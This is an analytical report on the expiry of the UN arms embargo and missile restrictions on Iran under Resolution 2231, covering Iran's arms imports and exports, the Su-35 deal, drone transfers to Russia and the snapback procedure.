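President Trump had signed it four weeks before the deadline. Under the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13949* (2020), the secretary of state, after consulting the Treasury, can freeze the American assets of any person or organisation that "materially contributes" to supplying arms to or from Iran. The order also applies to:

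- spare parts
- training, finance, advice and other services connected with making, maintaining or using the arms
- anyone who gives material support to a person already listed under the order

It bars the people concerned from entering the United States and forbids Americans to do business with them. A foreign arms company that needs dollars or an American bank therefore has a lot to lose, even if it owns nothing in the United States.

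The order was in some respects stricter than the UN rule it was meant to back up, because it applies to arms in general, not just heavy weapons, and has no end date. But a government that ignores it breaks no obligation to the United Nations, and the severity of the penalty depends on how much the seller values access to the American economy.

The United States used Executive Order 13949 against both Iranian and foreign targets. Iran Watch's *Designation of Individuals and Entities Pursuant to Executive Order 13949* (2021) reproduces a notice that lists Iran's defence ministry, its Defense Industries Organization and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The compliance company Visual Compliance quotes a 2024 notice that adds Iran's air force, the Russian Aerospace Forces and Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter.

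### The buying spree that did not come

In 2020 many people expected Iran to start buying weapons abroad. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that it would be able to buy new combat aircraft from Russia or China. Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council that it was about to set off a regional arms race by letting Iran buy "sophisticated missile batteries, fighter jets, tanks". *The End of the Arms Embargo on Iran*, published by the Israeli think tank JCPA, predicted that Tehran would try to acquire anti-aircraft systems and even the Chinese J-20 stealth fighter. John McCain had made a similar forecast in 2015.

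There were some grounds for this. Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman, in *Developments among the recipients of major arms, 2016–20*, mention press reports that China and Iran had drafted a partnership that included developing weapons together, and a Russian promise to pursue arms cooperation with Iran in a "calm fashion". They found no public sign of any new contract for major arms by the end of 2020. That proved little, because the embargo had lapsed only ten weeks earlier, which is a short time in which to arrange a purchase such as a fighter aircraft.

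The figures for the next five years are much more informative. SIPRI's database covers actual deliveries of major arms, such as aircraft, warships, armoured vehicles and missiles. SIPRI measures these by volume in a common unit, not by price, and groups the results into five-year periods because single years vary so much. Two of these periods fall almost exactly on either side of the end of the embargo. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the figures below, and the global import shares come from SIPRI's other publications.

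| Iran's trade in major arms | 2016–20 | 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Middle Eastern imports | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Share of world imports | 0.3% | less than 0.05% |
| Suppliers | Russia only | Russia only |
| Share of world exports | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The Middle East imported 13 per cent less in the second period, so the volume of Iran's imports must have fallen by about four fifths. According to The Jerusalem Post, the only deliveries SIPRI recorded were several Yak-130 trainer aircraft from Russia, and Iran ranked 101st among the world's arms importers. Qatar received 100 combat aircraft in the same five years.

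SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Iran* notes that the embargo never covered larger land-based air-defence systems or most small arms. If Russia kept to the rules, its deliveries in 2016–20 must have been of these exempt weapons, unless the Security Council had approved them, and the United States could have blocked that. The 0.9 per cent therefore probably consists mostly of weapons Iran could buy all along, so the drop should not be read as an effect of the embargo ending. Iran's imports of the restricted weapons are better described as rising from almost nothing to a few trainer aircraft.

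The arms race Craft had warned of did not appear in the region's total arms purchases either. Qatar and Kuwait bought much more than before, while Saudi Arabia bought much less.

### The Su-35s

Pompeo was right on one point, that Iran would order Russian combat aircraft. It ordered the Su-35, a modern multirole fighter. *Iran says Russian Su-35 fighter jets will arrive only after war* (2026), from the independent Russian outlet The Insider, traces how the promised delivery dates slipped.

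The sale probably dates from 2022. Antonio Giustozzi of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote that documents had emerged showing an agreement that year for 48 aircraft. Russia was to supply 24 that it had built for Egypt, which had backed out of the purchase, and then 24 new ones in 2026 and 2027. In January 2023 a member of the Iranian parliament's security commission said that the first would arrive that spring and that Iran had also ordered Russian air-defence systems, missile systems and helicopters.

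No fighters arrived in spring 2023. In November 2024 the German aviation magazine *Flug Revue* reported that Russia had handed over two Su-35s at the factory and flown them to Tehran in pieces aboard a cargo plane. In January 2025 an Iranian general confirmed that Iran had bought Su-35s, but would not say how many or whether any had arrived. In April 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies said that satellite pictures and other public images did not support the magazine's report, though it had confirmed by satellite that Algeria had received Su-35s.

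By the summer of 2026, the delay seems to have been due to Iran as much as Russia. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since the end of February. *Flug Revue* reported in July that about 20 fighters apparently built for Iran were still in Russia, partly because the Hamadan air base that was supposed to house them was damaged. In August, Giustozzi cited Iranian air force sources who said that Russia had been ready to deliver 20 in the second half of July, but that Tehran had postponed delivery for fear that American strikes would destroy them before they could reach underground shelters. An Iranian army spokesman, Mohammad Akraminia, said in interviews reported in early November that the pilots had finished training and the aircraft would arrive after the war.

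Six years after the embargo ended, Iran has a fighter contract and trained pilots, but nobody outside the two governments has confirmed that any Su-35 has arrived. Several of these details come from unnamed sources, who may be wrong about the numbers. Their accounts are broadly consistent with Akraminia's public statement, though he gave no number.

The air-defence systems and helicopters promised in 2023 do not appear among SIPRI's recorded deliveries up to the end of 2025. Reports have also linked Iran to Chinese fighters, air-defence systems and anti-ship missiles, but Zain Hussain, a researcher at SIPRI, said in March 2026 that Russia was the only state to have supplied Iran with major arms in the past decade. SIPRI's data rule out any large, visible Chinese rearmament of Iran in the five years when UN rules allowed it. However, the data stop at December 2025 and could miss a secret delivery,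 so something could have arrived during the war.

The UK government holds that the UN arms embargo came back into force on 28 September 2025, which Russia disputes. On the British view, Iran had almost five years in which it could lawfully take delivery of its fighters, but they did not arrive in time.

### Iran as a seller

Iran's leaders had made a different prediction from Pompeo's. Three days after the embargo lapsed, *What Iran might sell now that the UN arms embargo expired* (Czulda, 2020) reported that President Rouhani expected Iran to sell more arms than it bought. Amir Hatami, the defence minister, said the same. They turned out to be correct. In 2016–20 Iran's share of world arms imports was about three times its share of exports, but in 2021–25 its share of exports was more than five times its share of imports.

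The volume of Iran's arms exports grew by 395 per cent between the two periods, making it the world's 25th largest arms exporter. Russia took 73 per cent of the total, mostly drones and missiles for its war in Ukraine. Venezuela took 17 per cent and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, took 9.1 per cent. Exports to recipients other than Russia were still about a third larger than Iran's total exports in 2016–20. George and colleagues also name Iran among the suppliers of the Sudanese armed forces.

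It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the end of the embargo. Russia sought drones because it had failed to win quickly in Ukraine, and it would have wanted them whatever the UN rules were. But the end of paragraph 6(b) removed the clearest legal obstacle, because the United States could have vetoed any exception. After October 2020, the remaining UN rules covered only missile-related goods, so the two sides could argue over whether a given drone counted.

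The end of the embargo made very little difference to Iran's arming of the Houthis, which was under way well before 2020. In November 2019, while the export ban was still in force, the United States seized cruise missile parts at sea. The British navy took parts from two small boats south of Iran in January and February 2022, and UN officials compared the two sets. In a December 2022 report to the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General said they had many similarities in design, dimensions, manufacturers and part numbers. They also resembled debris from missiles that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2019 and 2022.

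Three of the five jet engines from the British seizures carried manufacturing dates. One was made in August 2020, two months before the ban ended in October, and the others in June and November 2021. A manufacturing date does not show when an engine left Iran, but the dates are consistent with production continuing largely unaffected by the end of the ban. In 2020, Ravanchi had denied any "arms proliferation" by Iran.

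SIPRI has recorded Iran transferring anti-aircraft missiles, anti-ship missiles, attack drones and reconnaissance drones to the Houthis between 2020 and 2023. Its records of transfers to Hezbollah in Lebanon run from 1989 to 2023, including the thirteen years of the export ban. Hussain warned that these figures are incomplete because the suppliers work in secret. The gaps also weaken any comparison of transfers before and after the ban ended, since an increase in recorded transfers could partly reflect more seizures, or more use of the weapons where others could collect the debris.

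The legal position barely changed for these customers either. A separate UN embargo continued to prohibit arms for the Houthis after October 2020, and the missile restrictions still applied to their longer-range cruise missiles. Iran disregarded the rules on Yemen both before and after the export ban ended. The ban may have had more effect on governments that did not want to be caught buying from Iran. Venezuela could be an example, but the published five-year totals do not show whether its purchases began only after the ban ended.

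### Why Iran bought so little

Hussain suggests that Iran has imported few arms because it has "presumably" become largely self-sufficient in the systems it thinks it needs, and perhaps because it does not trust its potential suppliers.

The case that Iran had become self-sufficient is strong for missiles and drones. Iran imported far more arms in the 1990s. From 2006 the Security Council's growing restrictions pushed it to expand its own production, and when it exchanged fire with Israel in 2025 it relied mostly on missiles it had made itself. The embargo had already changed what Iran wanted to buy by the time it ended, and Iran was not going to scrap a drone industry it had spent fourteen years building just because imports had become legal.

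The explanation fails for aircraft. Iran would hardly have ordered dozens of Su-35s, or trained pilots to fly them, if it could build equivalent aircraft itself. Akraminia said in November 2026 that Iran intended to keep buying advanced combat aircraft abroad. Iran certainly wanted to buy, so something else must have held up the deliveries.

A lack of money is one possible explanation. Iran had been under heavy American sanctions since 2018, and a modern fighter fleet is expensive to buy and run. Iran's military budget was probably also smaller than the usual statistics implied. Bourse & Bazaar, an economic research group that specialises in the region, argued that SIPRI had overstated the budget for years, and that in 2021 Iran was the world's 39th largest military spender, not the 14th. Czulda attributed Rouhani's interest in exports to Iran's need for income from something other than oil,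 which also suggests that money was short. But a lack of money cannot be the full explanation if Russia really had 20 finished aircraft waiting in July 2026.

The effect of Washington's threat to punish arms dealers is harder to assess. It did not stop Russia from selling fighters, and by the time Washington applied the order to Rosoboronexport, Russia was under so many Western sanctions that one more can have made little difference. The order may have deterred China, which had far more trade with the United States to lose and delivered nothing. But Bourse & Bazaar thought in October 2020 that China was unlikely to make significant sales to Iran any time soon, and China was also trying to win customers elsewhere in the Middle East, where several governments regarded Iran as their main enemy. Either the fear of American penalties or the wish to win those customers would have been enough to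 hold China back. The broader American sanctions probably did more than the order to prevent sales, because they limited what Iran could pay.

Russia had its own reasons for delay. Its arms exports fell by 64 per cent between the two periods, and its sales to the Middle East by 98 per cent, although George and colleagues attribute the overall fall mainly to smaller deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. The war in Ukraine also left Russia with fewer arms to spare. Yet it supplied Su-35s to Algeria while Iran was still waiting, which suggests that Russia did not give Iran priority and gave Iranian officials some reason to distrust it.

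None of these explanations depends on the UN embargo, and most of them already applied before October 2020. The embargo's critics in Tehran and its defenders in Washington had both treated it as what kept Iran from having a modern air force. In the first five years after it ended, an extension would have prevented the delivery of a few trainer aircraft and made the Su-35 contract unlawful. That contract could still matter a great deal if Russia delivers all 48 aircraft, in which case the predictions made in 2020 will look premature.

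## What happened when the missile restrictions lapsed in 2023?

The missile restrictions expired on 18 October 2023, three years after the arms embargo. While they were in force, Iran regularly launched ballistic missiles and almost certainly supplied Russia with drones whose export required Security Council approval. Since they expired, Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It made most of them itself, and no binding UN rule had covered its domestic production since January 2016.

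### The launches

On 7 and 9 March 2016, less than two months after Annex B took effect, Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched ballistic missiles during a military exercise. American experts briefed the Council's members on 1 April. They concluded that the missiles were inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon, based on the test that the E3 would repeat in 2020: a payload of at least 500 kilograms and a range of at least 300 kilometres. Iran replied that the resolution did not prohibit conventional military activity and that it had never sought nuclear weapons.

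The Council had asked Spain's ambassador to oversee its work on the resolution that year. In his *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator*, Oyarzun Marchesi (2016) reported that members disagreed about whether the resolution covered the launches. Some accused Iran of defying the Council and wanted a response. Others pointed out that the Council had only "called upon" Iran not to carry out such launches, and the ambassador declared the discussion "exhausted".

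The Council never got any further. Over the next seven years, Western governments and Israel sent letters complaining about Iranian launches, and Iran and Russia sent letters rejecting the complaints. In May 2023 Iran tested the Khorramshahr-4, with a claimed range of 2,000 kilometres and a payload of 1,500 kilograms, three times the American threshold. The E3 complained about that missile and about Iran's space rockets, which they said used virtually the same technology. The last launch they reported before the restrictions ended was of a Qased space rocket three weeks earlier, on 27 September 2023.

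FDD's *FAQ* (2023), from a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, counts at least 228 ballistic missiles that Iran launched between the deal and the end of 2022, or about 30 a year. That total includes missiles fired in combat. A Revolutionary Guard commander said more than 70 missiles had hit targets in northern Iraq in one operation in September 2022.

The figure is good evidence that the Council's call did not stop Iran from launching missiles. It does not establish 228 violations, because the call was not binding and Iran denied that its missiles were "designed to be capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran might have launched more without the call, although there is little sign of that. The clearest limit on its missiles was Iran's own maximum range of 2,000 kilometres.

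FDD partly blames the loss of the old panel of experts. After January 2016 the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, took over the panel's work. When a government invited them, staff examined missile debris and parts that had been seized. A panel would have produced more evidence, but it could not have settled the disagreement over the launches, because nobody disputed that Iran had fired the missiles in March 2016.

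### The range and payload test

The two figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its members are most reluctant to export "Category I" items, which include complete rockets that can carry that weight that far.

Russia belongs to the regime but rejected this test for Iran's launches. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the figures "a mere reference tool for exporting States" in the Russian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 17 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). He also objected to the E3 calling Category I rockets the "systems of most concern", because the regime's guidelines call them the "items of greatest sensitivity".

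That last complaint is trivial, but Nebenzia was right that paragraph 3, on Iran's own missile activity, contains no figures for range or payload, though the Council could have included them. However, he proposed no other way to tell whether a missile was designed to be capable of carrying a nuclear weapon, which left Iran's word as the only test.

Paragraph 4 used the regime's own list to define which transfers needed approval. According to the United Nations' December 2022 report on the resolution, the list includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres or more, whatever their payload. Transferring a drone with a small warhead therefore needed approval if it could fly that far, even though it could not carry a nuclear weapon.

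### The drones in Ukraine

Russia began using Iranian-designed drones against Ukraine on a large scale in September 2022. On 17 October Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, told the UN in a letter that Iran had supplied them in breach of paragraph 4. He argued that the Shahed and Mohajer drones were covered because they could fly at least 300 kilometres, according to Ukrinform's *UN Secretariat examining information about Iran's transfers of drones to Russia*. Four days later the E3 and the United States made the same accusation. They added that the sale also broke the asset freeze, because one of the manufacturers was on the UN's sanctions list.

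At first, Iran denied supplying drones for use in Ukraine, and Russia denied that its forces had used Iranian drones, according to Reuters' *West presses U.N. chief to inspect drones used by Russia in Ukraine* (2022). Davenport's *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire* (2023) reports that Iran later admitted sending Russia some drones before the invasion but said the resolution did not cover them.

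Iran argued that paragraph 4 only restricted goods if the exporting state itself judged that they could help someone develop a means of delivering nuclear weapons. On this view Iran did not need approval, because it had judged that its drones could not.

The Western reading fits the text much better, because the other reading leaves out half of the sentence. Paragraph 4 covers everything on the list *and* any other goods that a state judges could help deliver a nuclear weapon. The second part gives governments some discretion over unlisted goods. If it also governed listed goods, the list would serve no purpose, and any exporter could exempt itself. The resolution was about nuclear weapons, but it restricted a small attack drone because the Council had chosen a broad list.

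Physical evidence also implicated Iran. After obtaining two drones that Ukraine had recovered, Britain identified them as a Shahed-131 and a Shahed-136. The United Nations said Ukraine had reported finding an Iranian engine and servomotor in the debris, along with a type of gyroscope that UN staff had seen in the remains of drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

UN staff did not examine the debris in Ukraine, despite repeated invitations. Western diplomats told Axios' *Scoop* (2022) that Russia had put heavy pressure on Secretary-General António Guterres and threatened to stop cooperating on the shipping corridor for Ukrainian grain. A UN source told Axios that the pressure came from both sides. In the Council, the American diplomat Robert Wood accused the Secretariat of "apparently yielding to Russian threats" (Malay Mail, 2022). Guterres said he was considering the matter as part of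 the UN's overall work on the war.

The Secretariat probably had a sufficient mandate to inspect drones in Ukraine, though Russia argued that it had none. In October 2022, the month the dispute began, UN staff travelled to Britain to examine seized missile parts under the same resolution. The UN's chief lawyer also told the Council that it had anticipated findings and recommendations in its 2016 working arrangements. Guterres had a political reason to be careful, since the grain corridor helped feed people far from the war.

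In October 2023, Britain and the United States showed drone debris to UN staff at a briefing. The Secretary-General's next report, in December, contained no conclusion about the debris, and by then the restriction had expired. The UN never ruled on whether Russia, a permanent Security Council member that had voted for the resolution, had violated it. A finding of a violation would have embarrassed Russia and Iran, but Russia could have vetoed any penalty.

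### What ended on 18 October 2023

The call on Iran's missile activity, the approval rule for missile-related transfers and the asset freeze all expired without a vote. The freeze had covered 23 people and 61 entities, including Khatam al-Anbiya, the Revolutionary Guard's construction company, and Malek Ashtar University, which did research for the defence ministry. UN staff removed all the names from the Security Council's website.

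The missile restrictions lapsed on schedule in 2023, although Iran's nuclear programme was by then much further outside the deal's limits than it had been when the arms embargo ended in 2020. The IAEA could no longer verify the whole stockpile, but it estimated that Iran had 4,486.8 kilograms of enriched uranium on 28 October 2023. This was about 22 times the limit of 202.8 kilograms, which is the amount of uranium in the 300 kilograms of material the deal permitted. The United Nations reported that 130.3 kilograms of the stockpile was enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

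The United States had tried to win an extension in 2020 but did not try again in 2023. In July, Rome and Dugit-Gros wrote in *The Iran Deal's October Sunsets* (2023) that a new resolution was impossible because Russia and China opposed it. The E3 could still have used snapback. But European officials thought the threat of snapback was helping to deter Iran from enriching uranium to 90 per cent, and feared that using it would push Iran to do so.

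### The European measures that did not lapse

The nuclear deal also required the EU and Britain to lift a large set of their own restrictions on the same day, including bans on arms and missile technology and sanctions on more than 300 people and entities. European governments had to act to lift these, whereas the UN measures ended automatically. Rome and Dugit-Gros thought lifting the European measures would help Iran more in practice than the end of the UN restrictions, because its missile and drone makers could then look for parts in Europe.

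The E3 announced on 14 September that they would keep their restrictions. The UK Foreign Office's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023) cited Iran's "consistent and severe non-compliance" since 2019 and offered to reverse the decision if Iran returned fully to the deal. The EU confirmed on 17 October that it would keep its measures too.

Britain also moved the 84 people and entities on the UN list into its own sanctions law and kept 112 names it had listed itself, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023). Canada similarly decided to roll the expiring sanctions over into its own law, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada announces renewed sanctions against Iran for nuclear proliferation activities* (2023). The United States still had its own missile sanctions and added more names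 on 18 October.

The UN and European restrictions came from the same deal and were due to end on the same date. The UN restrictions ended because nobody could win a vote to keep them, while the European ones stayed in place because the governments that imposed them chose not to lift them. This is strong evidence that what happens by default can matter more than the expiry date.

Russia and Iran said the Europeans were breaking the rules. The day before the deadline, Nebenzia warned that keeping the measures would be a "considerable violation" of Resolution 2231. The E3 relied on the deal's dispute procedure, which they had started in January 2020. It lets a party treat an unresolved complaint as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". The E3's case was strong because Iran had been far over the nuclear limits for years, although Iran could answer that the United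 States had abandoned the deal first.

Iran's argument also had a weakness. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Statement on the Termination of Certain Provisions of the UNSCR 2231* (2023) relied partly on paragraph 2 of the resolution, in which the Council "calls upon" states to support the deal and avoid undermining it. The Council had used the same phrase about missile launches, and in 2016 some of its members had defended Iran by arguing that the phrase imposed no obligation.

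### The statement by 48 states

On the day the restrictions expired, the United States and its partners issued a joint statement through the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary network for stopping dangerous shipments. Davenport counts 48 supporting states, but the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023) lists 47. The Latvian Foreign Ministry (2023) also put the total at 47, so one state may have joined late.

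The signatories promised to intercept missile-related goods going to and from Iran, share information faster, strengthen their own laws and take "specific actions" against Iran's missile and drone programmes. The promises are sensible, but the statement sets no deadlines and includes no way to check whether anyone has kept them.

Fewer than half of the initiative's members signed. Russia, a member, did not sign. Neither did Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, although both had been hit by missiles that UN staff traced to Iran. Saudi Arabia had agreed to restore diplomatic relations with Iran seven months earlier. China, which is outside the initiative, did not sign either. The states most willing to act against Iran's missile trade were mostly ones that would not have sold it missile technology anyway.

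### Russia's and Iran's reactions

Russia's foreign ministry announced on 17 October that missile-related supplies to and from Iran would no longer need the Council's approval. The ministry did not indicate whether Russia planned to help Iran's missile programme, according to Dawn's *Russia says ‘not subject’ to restriction on missile tech* (2023). The Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had toured an exhibition of Iranian missiles and drones in September.

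Iran's foreign ministry said that the restrictions had "terminated unconditionally" and that Iran would now cooperate with other countries on defence without limits. It also asked every state to remove similar restrictions from its national law. Iran's retaliation against the Europeans was limited. After the E3's announcement in September, it withdrew permission for an IAEA inspector to enter the country. Davenport, writing shortly after the expiry, found no further cuts to inspections or new nuclear steps in response to the E3's decision.

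In *Expiration of UN Missile Sanctions Has Limited Effect on Iran's Arms Trade*, Kaleji (2023) expected little to change because Western sanctions and banking restrictions remained. He thought Iran's partners would stay cautious, although Iran would probably continue exporting drones to Russia. FDD had warned in September that Iran might speed up its missile tests and might be waiting for the restrictions to expire before sending Russia ballistic missiles.

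### Ballistic missiles for Russia

Iran and Russia had discussed ballistic missiles in 2022, but Davenport thought that American and European warnings had deterred Iran from sending any. On 10 September 2024, almost eleven months after the expiry, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Russia had received a shipment of Iranian Fath-360 missiles. Iran denied it. The United Nations' *Several Security Council Members Express Concern about Strengthened Military Cooperation* records that the UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that month of reports that states were transferring, or planning to transfer, ballistic missiles to Russian forces.

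The United States and the E3 responded immediately with sanctions targeting Iran Air, and the E3 also moved to cancel their air services agreements with Iran. In October the EU sanctioned seven people and seven organisations, including three Iranian airlines.

The Fath-360 does not clearly bear out FDD's warning, because Iran did not need to wait for the missile restrictions to expire before exporting it. The missile has a range of only about 120 kilometres, well below the 300-kilometre threshold for complete missiles. The UN rule that would have covered it was the ban on all arms exports from Iran, which had ended in October 2020. If Iran did wait for the missile restrictions to expire, it may have wanted to avoid an argument over components or technology.

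FDD had also suggested that Iran might choose missiles with a range below 300 kilometres to stay within the law. That fits the Fath-360 better, but Russia had a simpler reason to want the missile, which was that it could hit targets near the front and save Russia's longer-range missiles for more distant ones.

### Propellant chemicals from China

In January 2025, Western security officials told the *Financial Times* that two Iranian ships would carry more than 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China. Factories can turn this chemical into ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of solid rocket fuel. The officials estimated that the cargo could make enough fuel for about 260 medium-range missiles. In April, the United States sanctioned people and companies in Iran and China over such purchases.

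European intelligence sources later told CNN that another 2,000 tonnes had begun to reach Iran on 29 September 2025. Western governments say the old UN sanctions had come back into force the day before. China rejects that claim.

An approval rule might have made the first shipment harder, but it would not clearly have prohibited it. The control list named ammonium perchlorate but apparently not sodium perchlorate. Paragraph 4 left the exporting state to judge whether unlisted goods could contribute to a nuclear delivery system, so China would have decided. The later shipments suggest that China would have allowed the trade anyway, though they are limited evidence because by then China did not accept that any UN rule applied.

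### The arsenal in three years of fighting

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles, including over 100 ballistic missiles. It fired about 180 more ballistic missiles that October and, by Israeli estimates, roughly 550 during the twelve-day war of June 2025. In total, Iran fired more than 800 ballistic missiles in fifteen months, compared with FDD's count of at least 228 in the seven and a half years before 2023.

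In March 2022, before the restrictions ended, General Kenneth McKenzie, then the commander of American forces in the Middle East, said Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles. Iran lost a large part of its arsenal in the war that began in February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that American intelligence estimated in November 2026 that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles left, though officials had low confidence in the figure. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) reports that this was about half of the pre-war total, which would put that total between 3,000 and 5,000.

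These estimates are too rough to show how much the arsenal grew after October 2023. Even the lower pre-war figure would mean Iran had replaced most of what it used and lost in 2024 and 2025.

Iran's factories could replace missiles quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cites an intelligence estimate that Iran could still build about 50 a month in November 2026, roughly half of its pre-war capacity. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had said in March 2026 that Iran could no longer produce ballistic missiles. At the pre-war rate of around 100 a month, Iran would have needed eight or nine months to replace the missiles it fired at Israel in 2024 and 2025. Iran has formally abandoned its 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range.

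### How much did the lapse cause?

The end of the restrictions legalized some activities that Iran had already been carrying out and did not change the legal status of others. The table covers only UN rules, up to the disputed return of the old sanctions in September 2025.

| Activity | UN rule just before 18 October 2023 | UN rule just after | What Iran was already doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building missiles at home | Non-binding call, for some ballistic missiles | None | Mass production |
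| Launching ballistic missiles | Non-binding call, for some types | None | About 30 launches a year |
| Exporting missiles and drones that can fly 300 km or more | Council approval | None, except for embargoed buyers such as the Houthis | Supplying Russia and the Houthis |
| Exporting shorter-range missiles | None, except for embargoed buyers | Unchanged | Supplying armed groups in the region |
| Importing listed missile technology | Council approval | None | Seeking foreign parts |

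The lapse contributed very little to the fighting. Iran fired at Israel because the two countries were in open conflict, and a non-binding call would not have stopped it. Iran had already fired ballistic missiles in combat while the call applied, for example in Iraq in 2022.

The growth of the arsenal is harder to judge, because even a home-built missile can depend on imported chemicals, electronics and machine tools. If the estimates of fuel and output are right, the thousand tonnes of sodium perchlorate would have supplied only two or three months of Iran's pre-war missile production, but regular shipments of that size could have made a difference. Keeping the approval rule in force for longer might have discouraged some suppliers, but Iran had built the large arsenal it had in 2022 under that rule.

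The drone trade with Russia also began well before October 2023. By then Russia was setting up its own Shahed production, so it needed fewer finished drones from Iran. The expiry removed a legal objection to the trade and ended the UN's reason to investigate later deliveries, but Russia had already been taking the drones for a year despite that objection.

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thought the UN restrictions had "likely slowed" Iran's exports even though Iran breached them. Rome and Dugit-Gros gave more weight to Iran's habit of ignoring the restrictions. Both views can be right, because a government that wanted to buy openly had more to lose from breaking them than Russia or the Houthis did. Iranian officers claimed in 2023 that 22 countries had asked to buy their drones, and Israel put the number at about 50. If the UN restrictions had been the main obstacle, Iran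 should have gained many new customers after they ended. But Russia, Venezuela and the Houthis accounted for 99 per cent of the major arms exports that SIPRI recorded for 2021–25. Fear of American sanctions probably deterred more buyers than the UN restrictions did, though some of the interest may never have been serious.

The expiry made it harder to hold Iran responsible for later transfers. In November 2023 Israel told the UN that missiles and drones the Houthis had just fired at it had left Iran before 18 October. UN staff thought the weapons resembled earlier Iranian ones but could not establish where they had come from or when they had been transferred. Any later shipment to the Houthis still broke the separate embargo on Yemen. If a buyer was under no embargo, investigators would have had to prove when the weapon was delivered as well as where it came from.

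## Could lapsed restrictions be brought back?

By October 2023 the arms embargo and the missile restrictions had both expired, and Russia or China could veto any replacement. Resolution 2231 still offered a way around that veto. Its snapback procedure let a party to the nuclear deal bring back the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010 unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States tried this in 2020, but almost every other Council member disregarded the attempt. The E3 used the procedure in 2025. They and most of the Council hold that the old sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, while Russia, China and Iran hold that there are no UN sanctions on Iran.

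### How snapback worked

The procedure is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution that the UN Security Council adopted in July 2015. It had three steps:

1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of a problem that it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal.
2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the old sanctions terminated. Any member can propose one. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
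3. If the Council adopts that resolution, the sanctions stay off. If it does not, six older resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

States that want sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto, but here the states that opposed sanctions needed nine votes and no veto to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could each defeat that resolution alone. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because it required no resolution. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could also start the process, but it needed another country's veto or at least seven members who would not vote in favour.

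The notifying state did not have to prove its case, because paragraph 11 referred only to what that state "believes". The Council said only that it intended to consider the views of the governments involved. The same state could stop the process within the thirty days by reporting that the problem had been resolved.

Under paragraph 8, snapback would also expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Under paragraph 9, the planned terminations would not happen if the old sanctions had already returned through snapback.

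### What could trigger it, and what would return

Even repeated Iranian breaches of the arms and missile limits in Annex B could not give any state grounds for the notification that triggers snapback, because those limits were not commitments under the JCPOA.

That gap mattered most while Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Once Iran began to exceed them in July 2019, a government angry about drones or missiles could cite the nuclear breaches instead. But whatever its motive, no government could use snapback to restore the arms embargo alone, because all six resolutions came back together. Iran had also put on record that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal.

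The rules that returned were mostly stricter than the ones that had lapsed, and none of them has an end date.

| Subject | Rule under the 2015 arrangements | When it ended | Rule that returned, on the E3's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy weapons for Iran | Council approval for each sale | October 2020 | Ban |
| Arms from Iran | Ban unless the Council decided otherwise | October 2020 | Ban |
| Iran's own ballistic missile work | Non-binding call | October 2023 | Binding ban |
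| Assets of listed people and entities | Freeze | October 2023 | Freeze |
| Uranium enrichment | Allowed up to 3.67 per cent | Still running in 2025 | Binding ban |

Restoring the lapsed restrictions could, in principle, leave a government that had failed to extend a five-year embargo with a permanent one. The missile rule changed even more, because the 2010 wording about missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" came back as an order. For anyone who accepted the restoration, the long argument over "designed to be" no longer mattered.

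Under paragraph 14, the restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed beforehand, provided that carrying them out is consistent with the old resolutions. This exemption would not cover Iran's order for Russian Su-35 fighters, because the 2010 resolution forbids delivering combat aircraft.

### The American attempt of 2020

On 20 August 2020, six days after the Council refused to extend the arms embargo, Secretary of State Pompeo notified it that Iran was in significant non-performance. He acted as "one of the JCPOA participants identified in paragraph 10" of the resolution, according to the notification, which Craft (2020) circulated as *Letter dated 20 August 2020*. The timing was convenient, and perhaps deliberate, because a successful snapback would also have stopped the arms and missile limits from expiring, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program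 and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2020) explains.

The difficulty was that President Trump had left the deal two years earlier. Was the United States still a "participant"?

The United States relied on the literal wording of paragraph 10, which names it as a participant. In a legal memorandum that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated, it argued that this gave it a "fixed right" to start snapback. It said its 2018 withdrawal affected only the JCPOA, which it called a non-binding political arrangement, and could not change a Council resolution. Two facts noted by the Congressional Research Service helped this argument: the JCPOA has no withdrawal clause, and the Council had never passed a resolution altering America's status.

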